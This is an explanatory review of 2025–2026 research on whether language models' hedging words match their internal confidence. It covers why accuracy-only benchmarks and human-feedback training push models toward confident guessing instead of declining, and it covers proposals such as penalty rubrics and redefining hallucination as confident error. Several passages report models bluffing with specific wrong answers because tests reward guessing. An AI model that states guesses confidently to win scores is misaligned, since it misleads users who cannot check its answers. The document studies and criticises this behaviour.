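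### What a model's "probably" stands for

The judge in these tests interprets a hedge as a person would. But a model might use "perhaps" in its own way, always for claims it would repeat about 80% of the time. Readers would misunderstand it at first but could learn what it meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) looked for such private but stable meanings in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

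They gave each model questions from 11 datasets and told it to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when it was uncertain. For every phrase that a model used at least ten times, they measured the model's intrinsic confidence in each sentence containing it. They took the average as the level of confidence that the phrase expressed for that model on that dataset. They treated the absence of a hedge as one more phrase.

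The phrases' meanings were fairly stable within a dataset but less so across datasets. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average confidence to predict the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset, the typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. When they applied the average to a different dataset, the error was between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

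Question difficulty seems to explain part of this drift. In several models, the confidence that went with a given phrase was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations above 0.6. A model that says "probably" therefore tends to be more confident on an easy quiz than on a hard exam. Readers could allow for that if they knew how hard their question was, but people often turn to a model because they don't know the subject.

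The phrases also stood for similar levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan measured the spread by dividing the standard deviation of the phrases' averages by their mean. The result ranged from 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.29 for a small Llama model, with GPT-5 at 0.16. If GPT-5's phrases stood for 0.8 on average, their standard deviation would be only about 0.13. People put "possible" and "probably" much further apart than that.

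Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order from one dataset to another, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The correlation held up for one of the small Qwen models. For most models, readers would do better to treat any hedge as a simple warning than to read much into the choice between "probably" and "possibly". This makes it less likely that readers with different stakes could use graded wording to apply their own thresholds.

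One possible explanation is that models can't match words to probabilities. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested this by supplying the probabilities. They generated 100 sets of 100 sampled probabilities, varying the most likely value from 0.05 to 0.95 and how tightly the samples clustered around it. They presented the samples to nine models as predictions about floods, cancer, drug reactions, bets, restaurants or the northern lights. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

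The calibration score in this test runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, and lower when the model leaves phrases unused. GPT-5.4 has a usable vocabulary for probability. It scored 0.96 on likelihood, and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. GPT-5.4's phrases were also within 0.08, on average, of the values that experts attach to them.

GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on the certainty of the prediction, and no model scored above 0.40. The models kept to a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the samples. Giving them the summary figures, so that they had nothing to work out, did not help. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models' difficulty is in choosing the words.

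Part of the low score comes from how the researchers calculated it. With the logarithmic form of the penalty for unused phrases, a model that used only two of the seven could not score above 0.36, even if it ordered them perfectly. GPT-5.4's score also rose to 0.57 when they measured certainty by the distribution's variance instead of its concentration parameter. They add that avoiding extreme phrases may be sensible in a medical setting.

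Hedging a factual claim resembles the likelihood task more than the certainty task, since the model has to express how likely the claim is to be true. A model that does as well as GPT-5.4 on the likelihood task can choose suitable words for this. But Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave the model the numbers, and in ordinary use it has to derive them from its own internal state. Their experiment did not test that step, which could be the source of the poor match between hedges and intrinsic confidence in other models.

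### Sounding hesitant without being less sure

One might expect reasoning models to do better, because they can detect uncertainty before they answer. Gani and colleagues tested seven models, not all of them reasoning models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level and expert exam questions, legal reasoning and multi-step puzzles. A judge scored how decisive each step of the working was, and the researchers compared these scores with their three measures of intrinsic confidence.

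Decisiveness was only loosely related to accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, got 76% of the legal questions right but only 6% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Its average decisiveness was nearly the same on both, at 0.67 on the legal questions and 0.68 on the exam. The larger QwQ-32B scored 82% and 11%, and its decisiveness fell only from 0.62 to 0.55. A reader who judged by tone would have had little warning that most of the exam answers were wrong.

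Gani and colleagues measured faithfulness with a modified cMFG that covers only the range of confidence in which a model operates. These two models scored from about 0.65 to 0.79. Their scores can't be compared with the range of 0.5 to 0.7 from Yona and colleagues, because the confidence ranges differ and Gani and colleagues scored reasoning steps instead of final answers.

The most informative comparison was between two ordinary models and versions of them that other researchers had trained on long worked solutions in mathematics and science. The results below are for graduate-level exam questions, and intrinsic confidence is taken from the models' internal activations.

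| Model | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Modified cMFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning-trained | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning-trained | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The training made the models sound much less sure, but their measured confidence rose slightly. Their written reasoning became about ten times as long and filled with hesitation, self-questioning and corrections. These seem to be largely a style picked up from the training examples, though a person would take them for doubt.

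This result applies to small models and to their intermediate reasoning, which users may see only in part. Doubt expressed halfway through a solution can also be appropriate if the next lines resolve it. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on counting hedges, because a model can hedge much more often without giving the reader a better idea of which claims are shaky.

Prompts can have a similar effect. Gani and colleagues told reasoning models that they had good access to their own uncertainty, an instruction that had made ordinary models hedge more faithfully in earlier work. The prompt improved accuracy but left the reasoning models' average faithfulness almost unchanged. Liu and Cohan used the same kind of prompt on four ordinary models and found that their hedging phrases became harder to tell apart. The spread fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for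 a small Llama model.

The phrasing of a question also affects hedging, since models hedged more on Sadi and colleagues' incomplete questions. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that presenting the same numbers as a flood forecast or a restaurant recommendation changed how well most models put them into words, though in no consistent direction, and GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected. This evidence is minor, but it means that a hedging rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

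### Signs of error outside the hedges

Even if hedges reveal so little, answers might still contain other signs that they are wrong. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to find these signs. Their calibrator estimates the probability that another model's answer is right from the question and answer alone, without access to that model's internal workings or further responses from it. They trained it on 32,419 answers, each marked right or wrong, from seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

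On 1,953 answers to questions outside its training data, the calibrator distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.863. The confidence that the answering models stated when asked had an AUROC of only 0.610. Adjusting those stated figures to fit observed accuracy cut their average calibration error to 0.009, compared with 0.107 for the calibrator, but raised their AUROC only to 0.644, so they were still poor at identifying errors.

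Hayes and colleagues then tested whether the calibrator relied only on hedges. They deleted words such as "maybe" and "I think" from the answers and rescored the answers, and in a separate run they added such words. Deleting hedges raised the AUROC by 0.0009 according to the paper's table, or by 0.0015 according to its text. Adding them lowered it by 0.006 or 0.0185. In both runs, the calibrator kept nearly all of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

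The calibrator relied on more than the difficulty of the question. On 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others had not, it ranked the right answers above the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.726, whereas a program that looked only at the question would have to give every answer to it the same score. When the researchers removed the question and left only the answer, the calibrator's overall AUROC was still 0.805.

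The deletion test suggests that answers carry information about their own reliability, but that little of it is in the hedges. However, deleting hedges would also change very little if the answers contained few of them, and the test appears to cover only GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. Hayes and colleagues also report that the calibrator is weakest on the hardest tests, where even correct answers contain hedges, so cautious language may still affect it.

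The calibrator's success also may not show that the answering model had any uncertainty to express. The calibrator might recognize some wrong answers from its own knowledge, but a version about a tenth of the size did almost as well, so superior knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the result. It could instead have learned which kinds of answer tend to be wrong, without detecting any uncertainty in the model that wrote them. Readers have no such training, so they may see nothing unusual in an answer that the calibrator rates as likely to be wrong.

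Hayes and colleagues also took repeated samples from a small Llama model and used the agreement among them to predict which of its answers were right. Agreement predicted correctness as expected on short, easy questions, but its predictions were close to chance on the hard set, even with more samples. Hedges that matched this agreement exactly would have been faithful, but readers could have learned almost nothing from them about which hard answers were wrong. Yona and colleagues accept that a faithful model will state some wrong answers without hedging, and call these "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can remove.

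Even a much better signal would leave the reader with most of the checking when errors are common. Only about half of the answers in the test set were right. Hayes and colleagues calculate that reviewers who began with the answers the calibrator rated least likely to be correct would still have to check 79% of all the answers to raise accuracy to 95%. If they checked in random order, they would have to check every answer.

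The calibrator also worked on thirteen models whose answers it had not seen in training, with an average AUROC of 0.814. One was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, on which it reached 0.804 over 380 answers. That figure measures how well the calibrator judges Astra's answers, not whether Astra hedges its wrong ones. None of these 2026 studies measured hedging in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The strongest commercial models whose wording they tested were GPT-5.4, which was given numbers to put into words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was told to hedge when unsure.

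## Why training and testing favour confident answers

Developers train a chatbot's model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a large amount of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts it to follow instructions, answer helpfully and, if possible, stop making things up. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining produces false statements even when the text contains none. They argue that post-training fails to remove them because the tests that developers compete on give no credit for "I don't know". Their preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) made the same case. Three of the four authors work or used to work at OpenAI.

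The later paper's opening example is the question "What does PGGB stand for?", which three chatbots answered in November 2025. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund whose initials don't match, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked where the abbreviation came from.

### Errors from error-free text

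The proof that clean text still leads to errors compares two jobs, writing statements and marking them. The marking job is to sort a pile of statements into valid ones and errors, where half the pile comes from the training text and half consists of random errors. Any language model can do this after a fashion. It gives every statement a probability, so one can count a statement as valid if its probability is above a fixed cut-off. A model that rarely wrote errors would have to give them low probabilities, which would make it good at marking. Where good marking is impossible, then, the model must often write errors. In symbols,

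share of errors written ≥ 2 × share of statements mismarked − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors.

For a birthday, V/E is small because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, marking claims about it is a coin toss, so the share mismarked is close to a half and the share of errors written is close to 1. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities of whole texts, not the confidence a model states to a reader.

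How many errors this causes depends on how many facts the training text leaves out, which can be estimated with a method from Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in the text are for people whose birthday is mentioned only once, then about a fifth of any further mentions will be for people whose birthday the text never gave. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to this minimum.

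The result holds for facts that follow no pattern, in a simplified setting where each question has a single right answer. It doesn't explain every made-up answer. Chatbots have often invented references to books and articles, although authors and publishers tend to mention a publication in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is at fault in these cases, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Capitals of countries appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. If a model says that Koror is the capital of Palau, the error more likely comes from out-of-date text.

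Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not remove the problem either, because the proof allows for them. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would poorly predict text in which people usually give an answer. Post-training does not have to match the training text, so it can teach the model to decline. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint for general readers, rejects the claim that such errors are inevitable. For example, a small model that has not learned Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori.

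### Why a guess scores more than "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If the model's best guess has a chance p of being right, the expected score from guessing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

and the score from declining is 0. Guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday, so over thousands of questions a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues compares this to students who bluff in written exams. The bluff is usually specific, "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would have been honest, since only a specific date can earn the mark.

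Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests that featured on well-known leaderboards in June 2025, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An invented answer can therefore outscore one that admits to not knowing.

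Ranking models by accuracy can favour one that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. SimpleQA's designers did not intend accuracy to be the headline figure, but companies often report it that way.

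Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer. Its share of right answers rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its share of wrong answers rose to 76.7%. That works out to about 62 more questions answered in every hundred, about 6 of them correctly. So it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, and the usual scoring gave it no credit for that.

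The last step of the argument is that developers use such scores to choose among models, training data and methods. A technique that cuts errors but loses a few right answers then appears to make the model worse, so the developer drops it. This is plausible, and Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI put results from several of the ten tests in their launch documents. But nobody outside the companies can see how much those scores affect the decision. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which suggests that developers do not always reject a more cautious model for its lower accuracy score.

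The algebra also explains less about hedging than about declining to answer. On a test that marks only the answer, "I think it's Ngerulmud" and "It's Ngerulmud" earn the same point, and Koror earns nothing with or without a hedge. Such tests push models to answer, but don't by themselves push them to sound sure. That pressure seems to come from the people who rate the answers.

### Putting the penalty in the question

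The traditional cure for guessing in exams is to deduct marks for wrong answers, and Chow's rule for rejecting doubtful cases rests on the same idea. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if

p > L/(1 + L).

Kalai and colleagues call this threshold t. With a penalty of L = 3 points for a wrong answer, t is 3/4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 60%, an answer would lose 0.6 points on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), and at 90% it would gain 0.6. The threshold is 50% with L = 1, 90% with L = 9, and zero with L = 0, as in the usual test. A reader who can't check an answer faces the same calculation when deciding whether to accept it.

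An examiner can also present the penalty for wrong answers as a reward for declining. If a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0.75 and a wrong answer scores 0, answering again gives a higher expected score than declining only when the model is more than 75% confident of being right. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 turns these scores into 1, 0 and −3.

Some language model evaluations already penalise errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives a "net score" that deducts a point for each error. They propose that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, the model has to guess how bad an error would be, and a fixed penalty of 1 implies a confidence threshold of 50% for every question. That may be reasonable for a question about an obscure abbreviation, but a wrong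 figure for an elevator's weight limit is much more dangerous. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess freely when the penalty is zero and hold back when it is large. Kalai and colleagues also propose adding these instructions to the tests that already dominate the leaderboards, because separate hallucination tests attract little attention.

### An experiment with four models

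Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026 to see which kind of scoring would favour a more careful model. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers after a consistency check. For the check, the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer if they didn't.

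The results below are for questions that didn't mention any penalty. The share of wrong answers is the share of right answers minus the score with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Score with a penalty of 1, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.05, 0.28 |
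| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.07, 0.14 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With one point deducted for each error, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.52, because the check removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per hundred questions. Coverage (the share of questions answered) fell from 99% to 70%, and selective risk (the share of those answers that were wrong) fell from about 28% to 13%. The other three models show the same pattern, and a penalty of slightly more than half a point per error would have made the check worthwhile for all four.

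Telling the models in the question that errors would be penalised raised their scores even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as it had gained from the check alone. GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Gemini 3 Pro's only from 0.43 to 0.46. The models declined to answer more often with nearly every increase in the stated threshold.

But they didn't decline often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a model that answered only when it was at least 75% likely to be right would not lose points on average. So the models could adjust to the penalty, but they overestimated their chances of being right.

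Kalai and colleagues say that stating the rubric made the check beneficial at every error penalty, including zero. But they used a different check at zero. Declining to answer can't help when errors carry no penalty, so they replaced the original check, which had earlier lowered accuracy, with one that picks the better of two answers. The new check raised accuracy by one or two points.

They also describe current models as always in exam mode, which fits some of these models better than others. By calculation, Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1% of the questions with no stated penalty, while Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third. Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question included an instruction to make its best guess.

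Nobody trained a model on the new scoring in this experiment. It shows that a developer who used penalties would have a reason to adopt the check, but not that developers would switch or that their models would then make fewer errors in use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, and add that tests without a stated rubric have the advantage of resembling ordinary questions. In everyday use, the company still has to choose a threshold for the user.

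### Where a hedge would fit

The experiment counted every answer as right, wrong or declined. Kalai and colleagues say they kept this division simple on purpose, and that it would be desirable to adapt tests to wording such as "I would guess". Under a penalty of 3, a model gains nothing by writing "I think it's Koror, but I'm not sure", because a wrong answer presumably loses three points with or without the hedge. The proposal therefore encourages models to decline but does not encourage them to hedge.

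OpenAI's summary goes further than the experiment, because OpenAI also proposes partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty. An invented example shows how that could work. Suppose a plain right answer earns 1 and a hedged right answer 0.8, while declining earns 0. A hedged wrong answer loses 1 and a plain wrong answer loses 3. The expected scores for a model with a chance p of being right are then

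- plain answer: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3
- hedged answer: 0.8p − (1 − p) = 1.8p − 1
- declining: 0

The model does best by declining when its chance of being right is below about 56%, hedging between 56% and 91%, and answering plainly above that. Under the scoring that ignores hedges, it declined questions between 56% and 75% and plainly answered those between 75% and 91%. It would now hedge on both, so users would see more wrong answers in total but fewer wrong answers stated confidently.

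The small discount on hedged right answers strongly affects when the model hedges. If a hedged right answer earned the full point, hedging would score at least as well as a plain answer at every level of confidence, and the model would hedge everything it didn't decline. If a hedged wrong answer lost all three points, the model would never hedge. An examiner would have to set these numbers without knowing how readers respond to hedges. Kalai and colleagues make a related point about tests that ask for confidence figures. A model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but it may be better to withhold such answers, particularly from people who disregard warnings.

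### What raters prefer

After pretraining, developers usually have people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters dislike hedged replies, or the reward model gives those replies lower scores even though raters don't dislike them, the chatbot will learn to avoid them.

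Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect in nine models from 2023, drawn from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families. They gave the models 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 prompts. With a plain prompt, only about 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. Most answers did when the prompt asked for it, but the models leaned towards certainty. Across all the prompts that asked for reasoning or for a level of certainty, 20% of answers contained phrases such as "I'm certain" and 14% contained hedges. The hedges carried some information about accuracy, since hedged answers were wrong 68% of the time, compared with 47% for answers that expressed certainty.

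Language models' confident style seems to have come from training on human feedback. In both the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the versions trained on human feedback did the reverse. Zhou and colleagues also gave a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project a question about a capital city and the opening words of a reply. Plain openings, which readers take as confident, scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for openings that stressed certainty and −1.86 for hedged openings.

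The ratings behind that reward model show a much weaker preference. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. When Zhou and colleagues compared texts in pairs, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

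"Biased" may be too strong a word for the raters. The paired texts differed in more than their hedges. A hedged reply may also be vaguer or more often wrong, as the hedged answers in the same study were, so a rater who rejected one could have been judging its content. The reward model test does isolate the wording, but it used fragments such as "I think it's" with no answer after them, which the reward model wasn't built to score. The reward model might have amplified a small preference among raters, whether or not they had good reasons for it, but a test of one reward model can't establish that.

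Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more hedged examples to the training data and teaching raters to notice how they react to expressions of doubt. They also consider swapping the labels on some pairs so that the hedged text is marked as preferred, but warn that this could introduce new biases. Some training methods avoid relying on raters' preferences by rewarding the model when its confidence turns out to be accurate.

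These results are now mainly of historical interest as descriptions of particular chatbots. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 decline many questions without being told to. But declining is different from hedging, and the five open models that Sadi and colleagues tested in 2026 still gave about three quarters of their wrong answers without a clear hedge. Post-training doesn't always make models sound more confident, since the reasoning training that Gani and colleagues studied made small models sound more hesitant.

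### What OpenAI's own rules ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose (OpenAI, 2025). In its summary of the preprint, OpenAI also says that under the Spec it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be incorrect. In its written guidance, then, OpenAI asks for the opposite of what accuracy tests reward.

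But the Model Spec's rule on expressing uncertainty is weak. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in an earlier version, while "Do not lie" and the instruction to avoid factual errors are user-level rules, which rank higher. Under the October 2025 version, context alone can override a guideline, but a user has to override a user-level rule explicitly. Someone who writes "one word only" has arguably asked for an answer without a hedge. OpenAI also states that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

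Kalai and colleagues summarise the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec as ranking a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Under that ranking, a hedged wrong answer still counts as wrong, so the model should have given no answer. Ranking no answer above a hedged error matters because a model that hedges at 30% confidence will mostly produce hedged errors. OpenAI revised the Spec again in August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on questions with false premises, but mention no change to the ranking.

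Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague. If a right answer scores 1 and no answer scores 0, any penalty above zero puts a wrong answer last. By the algebra above, a penalty of 0.01 means a model maximising its score should answer whenever it is more than about 1% likely to be right, while a penalty of 99 raises that threshold to 99%. Two developers could therefore follow the same written rule, and truthfully say they prefer silence to error, yet build models that behave quite differently.

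### Whether users would put up with it

Another commercial objection is that people would leave a chatbot that kept answering "I don't know". A user notices at once when a model declines to answer, but may never find out that an answer was wrong. If one company's model declines and a rival's gives a fluent answer, the rival's looks better when the user is choosing between them. Leaderboards that reward guessing may reflect what customers want, in which case new scoring rules would change the rankings without changing the products.

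OpenAI's release notes give this some support. In March 2026 the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the change reflected user feedback. Users evidently complained about caveats, but they seem to have complained about overconfident phrasing too, and they would lose nothing if blanket caveats were removed. The notes don't show how many of the removed caveats were attached to wrong answers.

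One reply to the objection is that test results exaggerate how often a careful model would decline. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test on which it got few answers right even when it guessed. It would decline far fewer everyday questions, because it would know more of the answers. Users also lose little when the model declines well, and when GPT-5-mini was told to guess, most of the extra answers it gave were wrong.

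After declining to answer, the model can still search or ask what the user meant, and a user who wants a guess can ask for one. GPT-5-mini's behaviour under the two sets of instructions shows that a model can be cautious by default and still guess on request. This helps only if the user realises that the model declined as a matter of policy and has a guess to give.

A company would find hedged answers easier to sell than refusals, because they still give users something to work with. It therefore has a reason to prefer hedging even when confidence is so low that a penalty for errors would lead the model to decline. Users may also prefer a hedged answer if they can check it quickly. Otherwise, the company keeps them as customers by giving them answers it should have withheld.

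## Whether qualifying a wrong answer reduces errors or only recounts them

Declining to answer removes errors, but it also withholds right answers unless the model's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues call this loss a "utility tax" and use a simulation to estimate its size.

### What it costs to decline

In one simulation of 25,000 answers, a quarter were wrong, and each answer had a confidence score. Right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped, with an AUROC of 0.71. The researchers adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, then had the model decline every question that scored below a gradually rising cut-off. When wrong answers had fallen from 25% of all questions to 5%, the model had also withheld 52% of its right answers.

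To cut wrong answers from 25 to 5 per hundred questions, the simulated model has to withhold 20 wrong answers and 39 right ones. It still gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers a user sees are wrong. The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declined. If the target were 5% of the answers given, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers. That figure is calculated from the extreme ends of the simulation's two invented score distributions, so it isn't a forecast for any real model.

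Fewer right answers are lost as the confidence score gets better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues put the loss at about 28% of right answers for an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls below 5% only at about 0.95 or higher. They know of no method that comes near 0.95 on questions that demand a lot of knowledge. One well-known method, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. The good hedge in the hundred-answer example catches as many errors and marks about as many right answers as the 0.85 case, so it would need a confidence score near the top of the published range. The hedge's AUROC is only 0.77 because a yes/no hedge discards the finer differences in the score.

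Even a well-calibrated model loses right answers when it withholds wrong ones. It has to treat all answers at the same confidence alike, so withholding 100 answers at 60% confidence avoids about 40 errors but loses about 60 right answers. By calculation, the model has to decline everything below roughly 82% confidence to reach the 5% target in the simulation, although answers just under that cut-off are right about four times out of five. Calibration makes the 82% figure accurate, but the model would need better discrimination to move its confidence in those answers closer to 0% or 100%.

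A cut-off of 82% makes sense if a wrong answer does between four and five times as much harm as a right one does good. That is far too strict for idle questions. Yona and colleagues warn that tuning a model to decline obscure questions often makes it evasive about familiar ones or less helpful with code, and that developers are often unwilling to accept the loss. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors. A few declined often and lost right answers, and none combined many right answers with few wrong ones.

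### Hallucination as confident error

Yona and colleagues propose hedging as the way out. Their argument has four steps:

1. Models can't fully separate their right answers from their wrong ones, so a model that must avoid every error has to withhold much that is right.
2. A model can report how confident it is, because its confidence depends only on its own internal state.
3. Trust suffers when a model delivers a wrong claim with confidence, so "hallucination" should mean a confident error.
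4. An error with a suitable hedge is therefore a hypothesis for the user to consider, and a model can offer it without hallucinating.

If this is right, the model can answer everything, keep all its right answers and still hallucinate rarely.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models can't fully separate truth from error. Besides the AUROC figures, they point out that probes trained to detect truth in a model's internal activations generalise poorly to new material. They also cite Joglekar and colleagues, who trained models to confess to misbehaviour and found that they learned to admit deliberate violations but not hallucinations, perhaps because a model can't report an error that it doesn't represent internally. A sceptic could answer that the information is there and that better probes will find it. Yona and colleagues reply that this assumes a single signal of truth that works for every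 obscure fact, and they doubt that one exists.

The argument depends only on the weaker claim that models today separate right answers from wrong ones imperfectly, and the published figures support that. The calibrator that Hayes and colleagues built, which read answers from outside the model, reached 0.863 on its own test set. But if models reached 0.95, declining to answer would lose so few right answers that there would be little reason to hedge instead.

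In principle, a model could plausibly report its own confidence. The information exists, since anyone can measure that confidence by asking the same question twenty times. The model could report that it sometimes answers Ngerulmud instead of Koror even if it can't tell which is the capital. In practice, models' wording still matches their confidence poorly, as the cMFG scores showed. Training could also teach a model to hedge without regard to its confidence. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare. Because models do make more errors about rare things, its hedges would look fairly well placed in an ordinary test.

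They therefore call for tests of what causes a hedge. One approach is to alter the model's internal state and see whether its self-report changes. Another is to check whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a different model can. An easier test would use only questions about equally obscure subjects and ask each one twice. If the model is no more likely to hedge an answer it later contradicts than one it repeats, it is probably reacting to the question rather than to its own uncertainty.

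The confidence a faithful model should report can also change for reasons unrelated to whether its answer is true. Yona and colleagues note that standard post-training makes models favour their most likely answer more strongly. Suppose a model answers Koror 12 times in 20 before this training and 19 times in 20 afterwards. To be faithful, it should now drop its hedge, even though it has learned nothing new about Palau.

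### What the new definition changes

The effect of redefining "hallucination" is easiest to see in the simulation. Suppose the model hedges the 59 answers in every 100 that it would otherwise have declined to give.

| What the model does with doubtful answers | Right, stated plainly | Right, hedged | Wrong, stated plainly | Wrong, hedged | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States them plainly | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
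| Declines them | 36 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 59 |
| Hedges them | 36 | 39 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

Under the new definition, hedging lowers the hallucination rate from 25% to 5% without withholding any right answers. This is what Yona and colleagues mean when they say the trade-off "dissolves". But the model still makes 25 false claims, and it now also hedges 39 right answers. A user who disregards every hedged answer is left with 36 right and 5 wrong, the same as if the model had declined to give the hedged ones. If she ignores the hedges, she accepts all 25 errors. Hedging serves her better than declining only if she can check a doubtful answer or has some use for it unchecked.

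Yona and colleagues don't claim that hedging corrects errors. They say that models should keep learning more facts, that developers already have strong incentives to teach them, and that hedging deals with whatever doubt remains. This answers the charge that they have given up on accuracy, but developers may still be tempted to change only the wording of answers, which could lower the hallucination rate under the new definition. The requirement that hedges match the model's confidence rules out the crudest way of doing this, which is to hedge every answer. Even so, the new hallucination rate means little unless the developer also reports how well the hedges match the model's confidence and how many answers were wrong in total.

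It is fair to call a hedged wrong answer a hypothesis, but the hedge is useful only while it stays with the answer. If a program copies only the name of a capital city from a hedged answer into a spreadsheet, people reading the spreadsheet won't see that the answer was uncertain.

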